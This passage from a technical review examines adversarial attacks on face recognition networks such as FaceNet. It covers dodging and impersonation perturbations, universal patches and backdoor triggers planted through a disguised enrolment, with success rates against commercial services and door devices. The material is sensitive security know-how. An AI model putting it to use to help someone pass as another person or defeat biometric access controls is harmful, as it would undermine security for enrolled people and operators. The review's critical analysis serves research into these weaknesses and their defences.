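where the last term is 1 for the target and 0 for everyone else. Take three people with probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, and let the third be the target. The derivatives are 0.63, 0.23 and −0.86. Reducing the loss therefore raises the target's logit and lowers the other two, with more weight on the current favourite than on the runner-up. The attack needs no photograph of the target, since the head's weight vector for that person already summarises the training photographs. It does need the person to be on the list.

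Without a head, the attacker needs a photograph of the target and pulls the embedding of the altered face towards that photograph's embedding. Anyone can be the target, including people who were not in the training data. Some attacks have to be adapted to this setting. For dodging, Yang and colleagues replaced the logits in Carlini and Wagner's method with the term $\max(t - D,\, 0)$, where $D$ is the squared distance between the two embeddings and $t$ is the threshold. Once the pair no longer matches, this term is zero and the method only reduces the size of the change.

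The choice between cosine and Euclidean distance hardly matters for the attack, because the two are equivalent for embeddings of length 1 and their gradients have the same signs. Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) tried both on several face networks in *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*. They attacked a system that replaces faces with synthetic ones to hide who is shown, and measured how often the output still matched the original person. With gradients from the system's own network, the average match rate at an FMR of 0.001 was 20.1% with cosine distance and 20.0% with Euclidean. They also had to adapt attack code written for classifiers, because face networks in practical use have no classification head.

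The relative difficulty of impersonation and dodging also depends on whether the system has a classification head. With a head, dodging is easier because any wrong name will do. An open-set system accepts two faces as a match when their distance is below a threshold, so raising the threshold makes impersonation easier and dodging harder. In Yang and colleagues' full-access tests, the 20-step attack needed a slightly larger change for impersonation than for dodging on FaceNet, but a smaller one on all 14 other networks. They nevertheless list among their general findings that impersonation is harder, but these measurements don't support that.

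### How FACESEC set up its tests

Tong and colleagues attacked five public face networks: VGGFace, FaceNet with its Inception-ResNet backbone, and three versions of the later ArcFace design, with residual backbones of 18, 50 and 101 layers. The open-set tests used these networks as downloaded, with the 100-person LFW gallery.

For the closed-set tests, FACESEC gave each network a new final layer with 100 outputs and trained it for 60 epochs (passes through the data) on photographs of 100 people from VGGFace2. Of the 181 photographs per person, 150 went into training, 30 into validation and one into the test, so the closed-set results also rest on 100 photographs. The images measured 224 by 224 pixels, which gave the attacker 150,528 colour values to work with, about twice as many as in the public FaceNet's usual 160 by 160 format.

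PGD altered the whole image within a bound of 8/255. Three other attacks allowed any colour but changed only part of the image: the frame of a pair of glasses, a face mask with a coarse colour grid, or stickers on the cheeks and forehead covering about a fifth of the image. Tong and colleagues tested these three only as digital edits. They expect real accessories to be less effective, since these face more constraints.

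The attacker knew the target's architecture, its training set, both, or neither. An attacker who did not know both had to use a surrogate model. Tong and colleagues combined the other four networks in place of an unknown architecture, and used different VGGFace2 photographs of the same 100 people in place of an unknown training set.

The label "zero knowledge" therefore understates what the attacker knew in the closed-set tests. The attacker knew exactly who was on the list and had many photographs of each person. This could be realistic for a system that recognises public figures, but much less so for one that controls an office door.

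### What the attacker needs to know

The table gives success rates against FaceNet with the 100-person head. The impersonation figures come from the paper's appendix.

| Goal | Attack | Nothing known | Training set known | Architecture known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging | PGD | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Dodging | Glasses frame | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| Dodging | Stickers | 1% | 1% | 92% | 100% |
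| Dodging | Face mask | 30% | 42% | 83% | 100% |
| Impersonation | PGD | 23% | 32% | 100% | 100% |
| Impersonation | Glasses frame | 0% | 0% | 28% | 99% |
| Impersonation | Stickers | 1% | 0% | 21% | 100% |
| Impersonation | Face mask | 0% | 0% | 26% | 99% |

For impersonation, the target was always the next person on the list, and only that name counted as a success. An attacker who knew nothing about the network could make it misname 83 faces out of 100 with PGD but could steer only 23 of them to the chosen name. Without the architecture, the accessories almost never produced the target's name. (With 100 trials, a result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.)

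FaceNet was one of the easiest networks to trick into naming a chosen target. When the attacker had full knowledge of the system, each of the four attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time, compared with 50% to 96% against the 101-layer ArcFace.

Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture helps an attacker much more than knowing the training data. The FaceNet rows seem to support this, most strongly for stickers, where dodging rises from 1% to 92%. However, Tong and colleagues started each closed-set model from the corresponding public network's weights, and they describe no other way of building one. A surrogate with FaceNet's architecture therefore probably began from the same weights as the target and differed mainly in its later training. If so, the "architecture known" condition is close to full access, and the jump to 92% overstates how much knowing the architecture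 alone would help.

An attacker who did not know the architecture had one advantage, however, because it attacked four networks at once, while one who knew the architecture attacked only one. With the training set known, plain PGD on the best single surrogate made FaceNet misname 42% of the faces, and combining four networks raised this to 73%. Adding a momentum term, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next, raised it to the 83% in the table. On the 50-layer ArcFace, combining networks even helped more than knowing the architecture. PGD dodging succeeded 87% of the time with nothing known, 90% with the training set known and 81% with the architecture known.

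An open-set test supports the claim better. Tong and colleagues trained another network with FaceNet's architecture on VGGFace2 instead of CASIA-WebFace. Dodging attacks computed on it with PGD fooled the public FaceNet 94% of the time. The attacks transferred only around 50% of the time between the ArcFace networks, which share a training set but differ in depth. Architecture seems to matter more than training data for PGD, though probably by less than the sticker results suggest.

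### How many of the successes are ordinary errors?

FACESEC's success rates include ordinary errors, and Tong and colleagues do not report how often the networks fail on the unaltered test photographs. With the zero-knowledge stickers, one of the weakest attacks, the closed-set FaceNet misnamed only one face in 100, so it is unlikely to have misnamed many more without them.

In the open-set dodging test, FaceNet failed 2% of the time against a version of PGD that applied a single change to five or more faces. Its failure rate without any attack was probably no higher, so ordinary errors explain very little of PGD's 83% or 55%. They may, however, account for a noticeable part of the 13% failure rate with stickers in the open-set test.

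The problem is even smaller for impersonation. When a closed-set network misidentifies a face, there is no particular reason for its answer to be the next person on the list, and in the open-set test the threshold already limits false matches to about one in a thousand.

### Are open-set systems more vulnerable?

Tong and colleagues also report that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones. The figures below are for the two networks whose zero-knowledge dodging results they compare directly.

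| Attack | FaceNet, closed-set | FaceNet, open-set | VGGFace, closed-set | VGGFace, open-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83% | 55% | 40% | 26% |
| Glasses frame | 13% | 54% | 23% | 79% |
| Stickers | 1% | 13% | 5% | 56% |
| Face mask | 30% | 62% | 26% | 67% |

The accessory attacks fit the claim, but PGD contradicts it on both networks. FaceNet's 28-point gap is too large to attribute to chance with 100 photographs on each side, while VGGFace's 14-point gap is less certain.

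The two columns for each network differ in more than the head. The closed-set faces come from VGGFace2 and the open-set faces from LFW. The closed-set attacker's surrogates were trained to distinguish the same 100 people as the target, whereas the open-set surrogates were general-purpose networks trained on other datasets. This may be why PGD did better against the head, although FACESEC has no test that isolates the effect.

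The accessory results may partly reflect the threshold. Covering part of a face is likely to lower its similarity to the stored photograph even if the covering has no adversarial pattern. An open-set system rejects the pair once the similarity falls below the threshold, while a closed-set system still gives the right name as long as the correct logit is the highest. A stricter threshold would make dodging even easier and impersonation harder. Whether open-set systems are "more vulnerable" therefore depends on the threshold and the attacker's goal.

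In the open-set impersonation tests, Tong and colleagues took 100 pairs of different people from LFW and tried to make one face match the other. Accessory attacks computed on another network mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, while PGD succeeded much more often.

### Newer results on the same backbone

Later experiments have concentrated on open-set impersonation by attackers without access to the target. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2024) is the closest to FACESEC's open-set test. It also uses LFW and a threshold set for an FMR of 0.001, with a slightly larger bound of 10/255 and up to 200 steps. Its attacks use the same objective of minimising the distance between the two embeddings, but compute it on a different network, MobileFace. A baseline attack computed on MobileFace alone made FaceNet accept the wrong person 7.5% of the time.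 The paper's method, which attacks many differently trained versions of MobileFace, raised this to 90.8%. A low success rate against an unseen FaceNet can therefore be due to a weak attack as well as a robust network.

Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) used an image generator to redraw parts of the face instead of adding bounded noise, and FaceNet was the hardest of their four networks to fool. Their altered faces matched the target on FaceNet 63.4% of the time on both FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, compared with 89% to 96% on the other three networks. Unaltered faces matched 2.1% and 0.8% of the time, so the attack accounts for nearly all of the FaceNet matches. An older noise-based method in the same comparison reached only 13% to 14% on FaceNet. These rates would all be lower at FACESEC's stricter threshold.

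Attackers with full access to a model have had little room to improve since 2021. In *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025), an iterative attack with momentum used gradients from MobileFace and fooled that network in 99.2% of dodging attempts and 100% of impersonation attempts. Against a ResNet50 that the attack had not used, the same images succeeded in 31% of dodging attempts and 43% of impersonation attempts, so here too impersonation was easier.

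## Making every face match one chosen person

With full access to a FaceNet-style model, an attacker can make nearly every photograph pass as a chosen person, but each change is designed for one photograph. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) notes that the attacker needs a new patch for each pair of attacker and victim. A universal targeted perturbation would remove this need, because it is one fixed change that makes the system recognise many different faces as the same chosen person. Someone could compute it once and give it to people whose faces they had never seen.

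Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, define it for any image classifier. For a target label $t$, the perturbation $v$ must satisfy

$$\hat{C}(x+v) = t \ \text{ for most images } x, \qquad \lVert v \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $\hat{C}(x)$ is the label the classifier gives to image $x$. The second condition is the usual perturbation bound, which they set at 10 out of 255. Since "most" allows for failures, papers report the share of images that receive the target's label.

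To find such a change for a face system with a classification head, the attacker minimises the average loss over $N$ photographs of different people:

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(S(x_i+\delta),\, y_t\big)$$

As before, $S$ is the system, $\ell$ is the softmax loss and $y_t$ is the target's identity. The photographs $x_i$ differ, but $\delta$ is the same for all of them. For an open-set system, the attacker averages the embedding distance to the target instead of the softmax loss. The computation is much like PGD, except that each step follows the average gradient of a batch of faces. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 steps with batches of 32 images.

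### What a classification head contributes

When the network has a classification head, moving the network's output vector $z$ in the direction of the target's weight vector $w_t$ raises the target's logit, whoever is in the picture. The attacker therefore needs to move the output vectors of all $N$ faces in the same direction, which can be read from the head's weights. This direction depends little on the lighting or pose in any one photograph of the target.

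In an open-set system, the target's stored embedding gives the attacker a fixed direction too, but it comes from a single photograph and the condition for success is different. Suppose, as a simplification, that the perturbation adds the same vector $u$ to $z$ for every face, that $u$ points straight at the target's embedding, and that the original face is perpendicular to it. If $u$ is $a$ times as long as $z$, the cosine similarity with the target becomes

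$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}$$

This reaches a threshold of 0.45 when $a$ is about 0.5, so the perturbation can leave most of the original face's signal in place. With a head, $u$ has to raise the target's logit above that of the person shown. If that person's photograph has a cosine of 0.7 with their own weight vector, all weight vectors have the same length and $u$ does not affect the person's logit, then $a$ must exceed 0.7 (ignoring the constants $b_k$). So a head gives the attacker a better direction to aim for, but doesn't always make the target easier to reach.

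### Why sharing one change is hard

The attacker cannot add $u$ to $z$ directly. They can only change pixels, and each pixel's effect on $z$ depends on the rest of the picture. If $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $z$ with respect to the pixels of photograph $x$, the gradient of the target's logit is $J(x)^{\top} w_t$. The vector $w_t$ is the same for every photograph, but $J(x)$ varies. Brightening a pixel on the edge of one person's nostril may therefore change $z$ quite differently from brightening the same pixel where it falls on another person's cheek.

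In a simplified example, two faces, A and B, have four colour values each, and a perturbation can change each value by at most one unit. Raising the values by one unit, one at a time, changes A's score for the target by 3, −1, 2 and −2, and B's by 1, 3, −4 and −2. A perturbation made for A alone raises the first and third values and lowers the other two, which adds 8 to A's score. One made for B alone adds 10 to B's score. The average gradient is (2, 1, −1, −2), so a shared perturbation raises the first two values and lowers the last two. This still adds 10 to B's score but adds only 2 to A's. If each face needs a gain of 3 to pass as the target, the shared perturbation works for B and fails for A.

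In FACESEC, Tong and colleagues used an objective that concentrates on the most stubborn face instead of the average. For dodging, it is

$$\max_{\delta}\ \min_{i}\ \ell\big(S(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Each step computes the loss for every face in the group and follows the gradient of the face with the smallest loss, which is the one the system still recognises most confidently. Applying the same idea to impersonation would help both faces in the example, since raising the first value and lowering the other three gives each face a gain of 4, which is enough. In a large group, however, one photograph that cannot be made to match can determine the direction of every step, whereas using an average lets the attacker give up on that photograph.

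### A pattern that outweighs the face

Zhang and colleagues argue that a universal targeted perturbation carries the features that the network responds to, while the picture it is added to acts as noise. People usually think of the adversarial perturbation as the noise.

Their evidence comes from VGG19, a network trained to name the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They gave the network a picture, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and compared the three sets of logits by their correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none. When they added moderate random noise to the picture, the logits of the sum had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the picture. When they added a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion", that correlation fell close to 0, and the correlation with the logits of the perturbation was higher. A perturbation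 made for one picture worked only in combination with that picture, and the logits it produced on its own had little to do with those of the sum.

If pictures act only as noise relative to a universal perturbation, it should matter little which pictures the attacker uses to compute it. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations from ImageNet's training pictures and from three unrelated collections, then tested them all on ImageNet. Against VGG16, the average success rate over eight targets was 75.0% with the ImageNet pictures and between 73.4% and 75.1% with the other collections. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the attacker seems to need real pictures.

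If this holds for faces, an attacker could compute the perturbation from almost any faces, without photographs of the people enrolled in the system. But Zhang and colleagues tested pictures of objects, and their main correlation analysis uses a single picture and a single target. A shared perturbation should be easier to find for faces, because aligned faces resemble one another far more than ImageNet pictures do. However, a face network learns to respond to small differences between faces, and those may be harder to override.

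The dominant features also reflect the particular network more than the target in general. A "sea lion" perturbation created for AlexNet, an older classifier, made GoogLeNet mislabel 55% of pictures but call only 0.01% of them sea lions. Between the closely related VGG19 and VGG16, the share labeled as sea lions was 45%.

### Several photographs of one attacker

Papers call a change "universal" whether it must work on a few photographs of one attacker, on any photograph of one particular person, or on anybody's face. A high success rate at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others.

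Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, studied an attacker who wants one change to work across differences in pose, camera angle and lighting. With full access to VGG-Face, a network that classifies faces among 2,622 celebrities, they minimized the sum of the target's softmax loss over $K$ photographs of the attacker, plus a penalty on the size of the change. They stopped when the network identified all $K$ photographs as the target.

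They measured noise as the root mean square of the change,

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(x(i)-x'(i)\big)^2}$$

where $M$ is the number of colour values, $x$ is the original and $x'$ the altered image. This is a typical change per value, on the scale from 0 to 255, while a perturbation bound limits the largest change. They judged noise easy to see when $\sigma$ was above 2.

For one attacker, the writer Michael Crichton, a single photograph needed noise of 1.75. A change shared by two photographs needed 3.60, and one shared by three needed 7.89. The noise roughly doubled with each added photograph, but it cannot keep doubling, because nine photographs would then need more than the entire 255-level scale. The method stops at the first change that works rather than searching for the smallest, so less noise might have been enough.

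The larger test, repeated ten times, had 100 randomly chosen people impersonate one another. With noise of 2 or less, the attack succeeded 39.9% of the time when the change had to work on one photograph, 2.28% when the same change had to work on two, and 0.6% for three. Part of the drop comes from requiring every photograph to succeed. If the attacker could change two photographs separately, and the two attempts were independent, both would succeed about 16% of the time. The measured 2.28% is far below that, so most of the difficulty comes from having to share one change.

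Li and colleagues also tested who could impersonate whom, using one photograph per attacker. At a noise limit of 1.5, young white men succeeded 25.65% of the time against other young white men, compared with 10.4% for randomly chosen pairs of people. At a limit of 2, they succeeded about 40% of the time against young white women and older white men, but 31.85% against young black men. The researchers conclude that skin colour matters more than gender or age, and that VGG-Face relies more on colour than on shape and texture. However, young white men were the attackers in all four comparisons, so the test does not show how often other groups could impersonate them.

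Differences between individual attackers were larger. At the same limit of 2, the actress Abbie Cornish could pass as 58% of the people on the list, the actor Aaron Yoo as 17.7% and the composer A. R. Rahman as 6.5%. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because most people in the dataset are white. Someone who resembles many people on the list has more easy targets, so the same attacker might do better or worse on a different list.

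These changes did not carry over to another network. A version of AlexNet trained on the same people identified none of 10,000 images altered for VGG-Face as the chosen person, although it misidentified most of them.

### Any photograph of one person

The Crichton experiment tested a change on the same photographs used to compute it. In *Label Universal Targeted Attack*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2019) set a harder test, in which a single change had to make the network identify one person as another in photographs not used to compute it. They attacked a ResNet-50 network trained on VGGFace2, to which they had full access. For each source person, they set aside 50 random photographs for testing and computed the change from the rest.

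The experiment covered five pairs of source and target, with a perturbation bound of 15 out of 255. The system gave the target's name to 88%, 76%, 74%, 86% and 84% of the test photographs, an average of 81.6%. A second version, which limited the total size of the change instead of the largest single change, averaged 78.8%. Ordinary errors can explain almost none of these matches, because the network chooses among thousands of names. The test photographs were not used to develop the attack, but they came from the collection used to train the network. With 50 photographs per pair, each rate has a margin of error of around 10 points.

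Li and colleagues found that even two photographs were too many, but they used a much lower noise limit and a stricter test of success. Akhtar and colleagues' bound of 15 allows a root mean square change of up to 15, more than seven times the level at which Li and colleagues found noise easy to see. Li and colleagues also counted an attack as a failure if it failed on any one photograph, whereas Akhtar and colleagues counted the share of photographs on which it succeeded. An attacker who can accept visible noise and failure on one photograph in five can apparently cover much of the variation in a person's appearance.

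Akhtar and colleagues designed the change not to work on everyone, reasoning that somebody might become suspicious if other people's faces were also identified as the target. In the second stage of the computation, half of each batch consists of other people's photographs, and the gradient for that half pushes the model's predictions toward their correct names. On the test photographs, only 1.9% of other people's faces received the target's name.

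This low leakage doesn't show how well a change could work on everybody, because the method suppresses that effect. The same method leaked much more on ImageNet, where between 24% and 56% of pictures from other classes received the target's label despite the suppression. Leakage there rose significantly when the researchers switched the suppression off, but they did not report that comparison for faces.

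Other researchers have used a single change per person to protect privacy. *OPOM* (2022) describes a mask that someone could add to all their photographs before publishing them. Its basic objective maximises the total distance between the embeddings of the original and masked photographs, which moves the masked photographs away from the person's identity without targeting anyone else's.

### Anybody's face

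FACESEC tested changes shared by different people, but only for dodging. Tong and colleagues divided their 100 test photographs, one per person, into groups of $N$ and, with full access to the network, computed one change for each group. The table gives the results for FaceNet.

| System | Attack | 1 face | 5 faces | 10 faces | 20 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set | PGD | 100% | 100% | 80% | 21% |
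| Closed-set | Glasses frame | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Closed-set | Stickers | 100% | 100% | 98% | 61% |
| Closed-set | Face mask | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Open-set | PGD | 100% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Open-set | Glasses frame | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open-set | Stickers | 100% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Open-set | Face mask | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% |

With the head, faint noise over the whole image works for five people and mostly fails for 20, while a coloured mask still works for 91 faces out of 100. The mask covers everyone's mouth and nose, and its coarse grid probably depends less on the exact position of each person's features. FaceNet was again one of the easier networks to fool. Against the 101-layer ArcFace, a mask shared by 20 people succeeded 67% of the time, and shared PGD noise only 3%.

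In the open-set PGD row, success falls from 100% to 2% as soon as five faces share a change, while on the other four open-set networks it stays between 68% and 96%. At that group size, the attack succeeded every time on the closed-set FaceNet, which started from the same weights. The drop seems more likely to come from a failure of the optimisation than from a special robustness in this one network, but FACESEC doesn't explain it.

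All of these figures were measured on faces used to produce the change, so a mask that works for 20 known people might fail for the twenty-first. It is also easier to find one change that lets many people dodge recognition than one that lets them all impersonate the same person, at least when the model has a classification head, because dodging works even if the model gives 20 people 20 different wrong names. Tong and colleagues wrote in 2021 that effective universal impersonation was "still an open problem" and left it for future work.

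Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *SAP-DIFF*, used LFW to test an attack that digitally places a mask-like patch on the attacker's face. They design the patch with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, starting from a blend of the attacker's and the target's photographs in the generator's internal representation. The method then moves the patch away from the attacker's features and towards the target's, and raises the cosine similarity between the altered face and the target's photograph.

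The method makes each patch for one attacker and one target, without averaging over many faces. Against FaceNet, the patches worked for 95.0% of 500 LFW pairs. Wang and colleagues then applied patches made for randomly chosen targets to 500 other LFW faces. The altered faces matched the intended target 73.0% of the time on ArcFace, 85.6% on CosFace (another widely used face network) and 99.2% on FaceNet.

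This fits the idea of a dominant feature rather well. The patch contains such strong features of the target that the face underneath hardly matters. It also hides part of that face, which gives it an advantage over faint noise spread across the whole image.

The 99.2% is hard to interpret because it is higher than the 95.0% for the faces Wang and colleagues made the patches for, whereas on ArcFace the rate falls from 98.0% to 73.0%. They may have reused only patches that had already worked, or the random set may have contained a few easy targets, but they do not report how many targets there were. If there were only a handful, even a test on 500 faces is weak evidence of how well the attack would work with other targets.

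Wang and colleagues also don't report how often the unaltered faces matched the targets. They set each threshold for the highest accuracy on LFW, which can be more lenient than a false match rate of 0.001, but unaltered faces should still match most targets only around 1% of the time or less. A more useful control would be a patch cut from an ordinary photograph of the target. If that alone produced many matches, the network would be recognising the parts of the target's face shown in the patch.

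Wang and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker only sends images to the network and reads the output, an average of 25 times per patch for FaceNet. The output has to be the embedding itself, and they acknowledge that the method cannot directly attack a service that returns only a confidence score. But their published algorithm also uses the gradient of the whole loss, including the part that passes through the face network. Embeddings alone do not provide that gradient, and the paper does not explain how to estimate it from so few queries. If the experiments used the network's own gradients, the attack was white-box.

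When Wang and colleagues tried patches made on FaceNet against three commercial services, the patches succeeded 0% to 6% of the time. Patches made on three networks at once succeeded 75.5% of the time on one service, but 5.5% and 19.5% on the other two. The attacks were on single pairs, so they do not show whether one patch would have worked for many people.

SAP-DIFF therefore partly answers FACESEC's question. It suggests that universal impersonation of FaceNet is feasible, even without a trigger planted in the network beforehand, if the attacker can obtain embeddings and cover part of the face, and the match threshold is lenient. SAP-DIFF does not test whether a faint change to the whole image could do the same at a strict threshold.

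Other recent papers still treat the problem as difficult. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes universal perturbations as hard to optimise and less successful than individual ones. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) presents a universal forehead patch that also fooled a FaceNet model it had not been designed on, but the patch is meant to stop the system from recognising the wearer. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) lists impersonation of a chosen target, especially without access to the model, as a research gap. Its generator produces a patch in one pass from pictures of the source and target, which saves time but still requires a separate patch for each pair.

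Some papers with "universal" in the title study the reverse problem. In *Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition*, Amada, Liew and colleagues (2021) alter one face image so that it matches many different people.

### Scoring a universal attack

How an experimenter counts successes can matter as much as the attack. Seven people in LFW have at least 70 photographs each, for a total of 1,288, and 530 of these show George W. Bush. Suppose an experimenter trains a head on these seven people, adds a perturbation aimed at Bush to all 1,288 photographs, including those of Bush himself, and counts how many the head classifies as Bush.

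A perturbation aimed at Bush that has no effect would still score 530/1,288, or 41%, if the head is accurate, because the head already assigns Bush's name to his own photographs. The same perturbation would score 5.5% if the target were Hugo Chávez, who has 71 photographs.

If $r$ is the share of the other 758 photographs that the attack turns into Bush, and Bush's own photographs keep their name, the reported score is

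$$\frac{530 + 758\,r}{1{,}288}$$

A reported success rate of 70% then means the attack worked on 49% of the other people's photographs, and a reported 50% means it worked on only 15%. The experimenter should therefore leave the target's photographs out of the count.

Even without an attack, a head trained on this subset may label ambiguous faces as Bush, because he appears in about 41% of its training examples. If it mislabelled 5% of the other people's photographs this way, 38 of them would be wrongly counted as successful attacks. The rate of Bush labels on unaltered photographs should therefore appear next to the rate under attack.

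A perturbation that merely makes faces unrecognisable could also send many of them to Bush, because his is the most likely name, and a clean baseline would not reveal this. Random noise of the same strength is a partial check. A better check is a perturbation made in the same way but aimed at Chávez. If the head also labels many of those faces as Bush, the original result mostly reflects its bias towards that name.

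The test faces must also be new to the attack. New photographs of one person are enough to support a claim about that person, as in the experiment by Akhtar and colleagues, but a claim about everybody requires new people. The seven-person subset cannot supply them because the head covers only six people besides the target. An open-set test on LFW can supply them if the experimenter computes the perturbation on nine of the standard folds and tests it on the tenth.

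Testing one target is not enough either, because some targets are much easier than others. In *Simple Iterative Method for Generating Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Hirano and Takemoto (2020) report that in one setting their method made VGG-16 label 57.6% of ImageNet test images as golf balls, but only 29.0% as broccoli. Zhang and colleagues tested eight targets on AlexNet, and their success rate averaged 48.6% with a standard deviation of 13.3 points. If target people vary as much as target objects, an average over five targets has a standard error of about 6 points, however many faces the experimenter tests.

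## Planted triggers that let anyone pass as an enrolled person

A universal targeted perturbation has to work against a model and a stored photograph that the attacker did not choose. An attacker who can tamper with either one has an easier task. They can plant a backdoor, which makes the system associate a visual pattern, called a trigger, with one identity. Anyone who shows the trigger then passes as that person. The system treats faces without the trigger as usual, so ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

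In all the attacks below, the attacker also controls the face or picture shown at entry.

| Attack | What else the attacker needs | When | Evidence left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation against an untouched system | The model or a surrogate | At entry | The entry picture, if the system keeps it |
| Trigger in an enrolled record | An insider's enrolment, and the model or a surrogate | Once, before the first entry | A record made from a disguised face |
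| Trigger in the training data | Some of the training photographs and, usually, their labels | Before training ends | The altered photographs and a backdoored model |
| Edited weights | The model file | Before the operator installs it | A file that differs from the original |

An operator can end the enrolment attack by deleting one record, whereas a backdoored model has to be repaired or replaced.

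### One disguised enrolment

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* studies the enrolment attack. An insider, such as a student allowed to register their own face, enrols while wearing the trigger, and the system stores the embedding of the disguised face. Strangers wearing the same trigger can then pass as the insider. The attacker does not alter the model or its training data, and needs no photographs of the strangers.

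If $x_v$ is the insider's photograph, $x_i$ a stranger's, and $x \oplus p$ means photograph $x$ with trigger $p$, the attack succeeds when

$$\cos\big(e(x_i \oplus p),\ e(x_v \oplus p)\big) \ge t$$

where $e$ is the embedding and $t$ the threshold. Against an untouched record, the second term would be $e(x_v)$, the embedding of the insider's bare face.

The researchers computed triggers on one network, MobileFace, and tested them on that network and five others, none of which was FaceNet. They made triggers for five insiders and tested them on 500 photographs of other people, using LFW, CelebA-HQ and two other face collections. The threshold for a match was a cosine similarity of 0.35, slightly stricter than any of the networks' own thresholds.

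They also ran a comparison in which the insider enrolled with a bare face and only the strangers wore a patch, computed to match the insider's bare-face record. The table shows how often LFW faces matched the insider when the patches came from CelebA-HQ photographs.

| Network | No patch | Patch at entry only | Trigger at enrolment and entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFace (known to the attacker) | 0.0% | 93.5% | 100% |
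| MobilenetV2 | 0.0% | 23.5% | 92.2% |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 0.0% | 17.8% | 98.6% |
| IR50-Softmax | 0.1% | 43.3% | 98.5% |
| IR50-SphereFace | 0.3% | 71.2% | 98.8% |
| CASIA-Softmax | 0.3% | 85.5% | 99.7% |

When the attacker had access to the network, tampering with the record added little. The 93.5% is itself fairly strong for universal impersonation with a visible patch. On networks the attacker had not seen, the disguised enrolment helped much more, raising success on ShuffleNetV1 from 18% to 99%.

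The attack was weaker with triggers computed from LFW photographs, which matched 74% to 84% of LFW faces on the five unseen networks. The researchers attribute the drop to lower image quality. Across all combinations of datasets, the lowest success rate was 52%, while unaltered faces matched at most 1.6% of the time.

The model is unchanged, so ordinary accuracy stays the same for everyone else. The insider's bare face may no longer match their own record, but the paper does not report how often this happens.

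### Why one record is enough

In an open-set system, each enrolment adds an embedding to the gallery, so users determine part of the decision rule. An insider who controls the enrolment photograph has some control over the embedding it produces.

Suppose, as in the earlier simplified example, that the trigger adds the same vector $u$ to the network's output for every face. Let the insider's and a stranger's original outputs have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other and to $u$. If $u$ has length $a$, the cosine similarity between the two disguised faces is

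$$\frac{a^2}{1+a^2}$$

This reaches 0.35 when $a$ is about 0.73. A patch aimed at an ordinary record would need an $a$ of only about 0.37, so the enrolment attack needs a larger push. However, the push can be in any direction as long as it is the same for both faces, so the attacker does not need to know where the insider's bare face lies in an unseen network's embedding space. This probably explains why the attack transfers so well. The trigger also hides part of each face, and if that halves the length of the original outputs, the required $a$ halves too.

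A closed-set classifier has no such gallery, and a new photograph does not affect it until someone retrains the head, so the attacker usually needs access to the training data. The distinction is less clear if the operator retrains the head whenever somebody joins, because the enrolment photographs are then training data too.

### Would any shared disguise work?

A network may produce similar embeddings for two people who cover the same part of their faces with the same object, even if the object wasn't designed to fool it. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* found that masking the same region in photographs of two different people made their embeddings more similar. A fair control would therefore give both people an ordinary object, but the main tests use bare faces as the baseline.

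*SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors in complete face recognition systems, provides a partial control. In some of its tests, the embedding network was clean and the backdoor was in the liveness check, which tries to reject printed photos and video replays. The clean network matched different people 62.5% of the time when they had the same digital glasses, 89.6% when the same pattern covered the whole face, and only 2.9% when they shared a small patch. None of these patterns was designed for the embedding network, so much of the enrolment attack's success may come from the shared covering alone.

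If ordinary objects can act as triggers, an operator can't rely on software that looks only for carefully computed patterns.

### Commercial services and door devices

The enrolment attack also worked on some commercial systems, with widely varying success. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* reports success rates of 99.6% to 100% on three services, and 43% and 19% on the other two, in digital tests with 500 photographs. The researchers then had five volunteers wear printed triggers made for five insiders, giving 25 volunteer-insider pairs. When enrolment also took place in front of a camera, the rates ranged from 8% to 96%.

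They ran the same test on three door devices with liveness checks, allowing up to three attempts per pair. The devices accepted 13, 25 and 5 of the 25 pairs. (The paper prints the first as 42%, but 13 out of 25 is 52%.) When the volunteers also wore face masks, every device accepted all 25. The paper gives no figure for masked volunteers without the trigger, so some of those matches may be due to the masks.

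A liveness check can stop many of these attempts. Le Roux and colleagues rebuilt the attack and multiplied the success rates at each stage of one system. The detector found 97.6% of the disguised faces, the liveness check passed 24.9% of those, and 97.1% of the remaining pairs matched:

$$0.976 \times 0.249 \times 0.971 \approx 23.6\%$$

This counts the detector and the liveness check only once. If the insider must pass the same checks at enrolment, and the two attempts are independent, the chance that both succeed and match falls to about 6%. An insider who can keep trying has a higher chance.

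### Triggers in the training data

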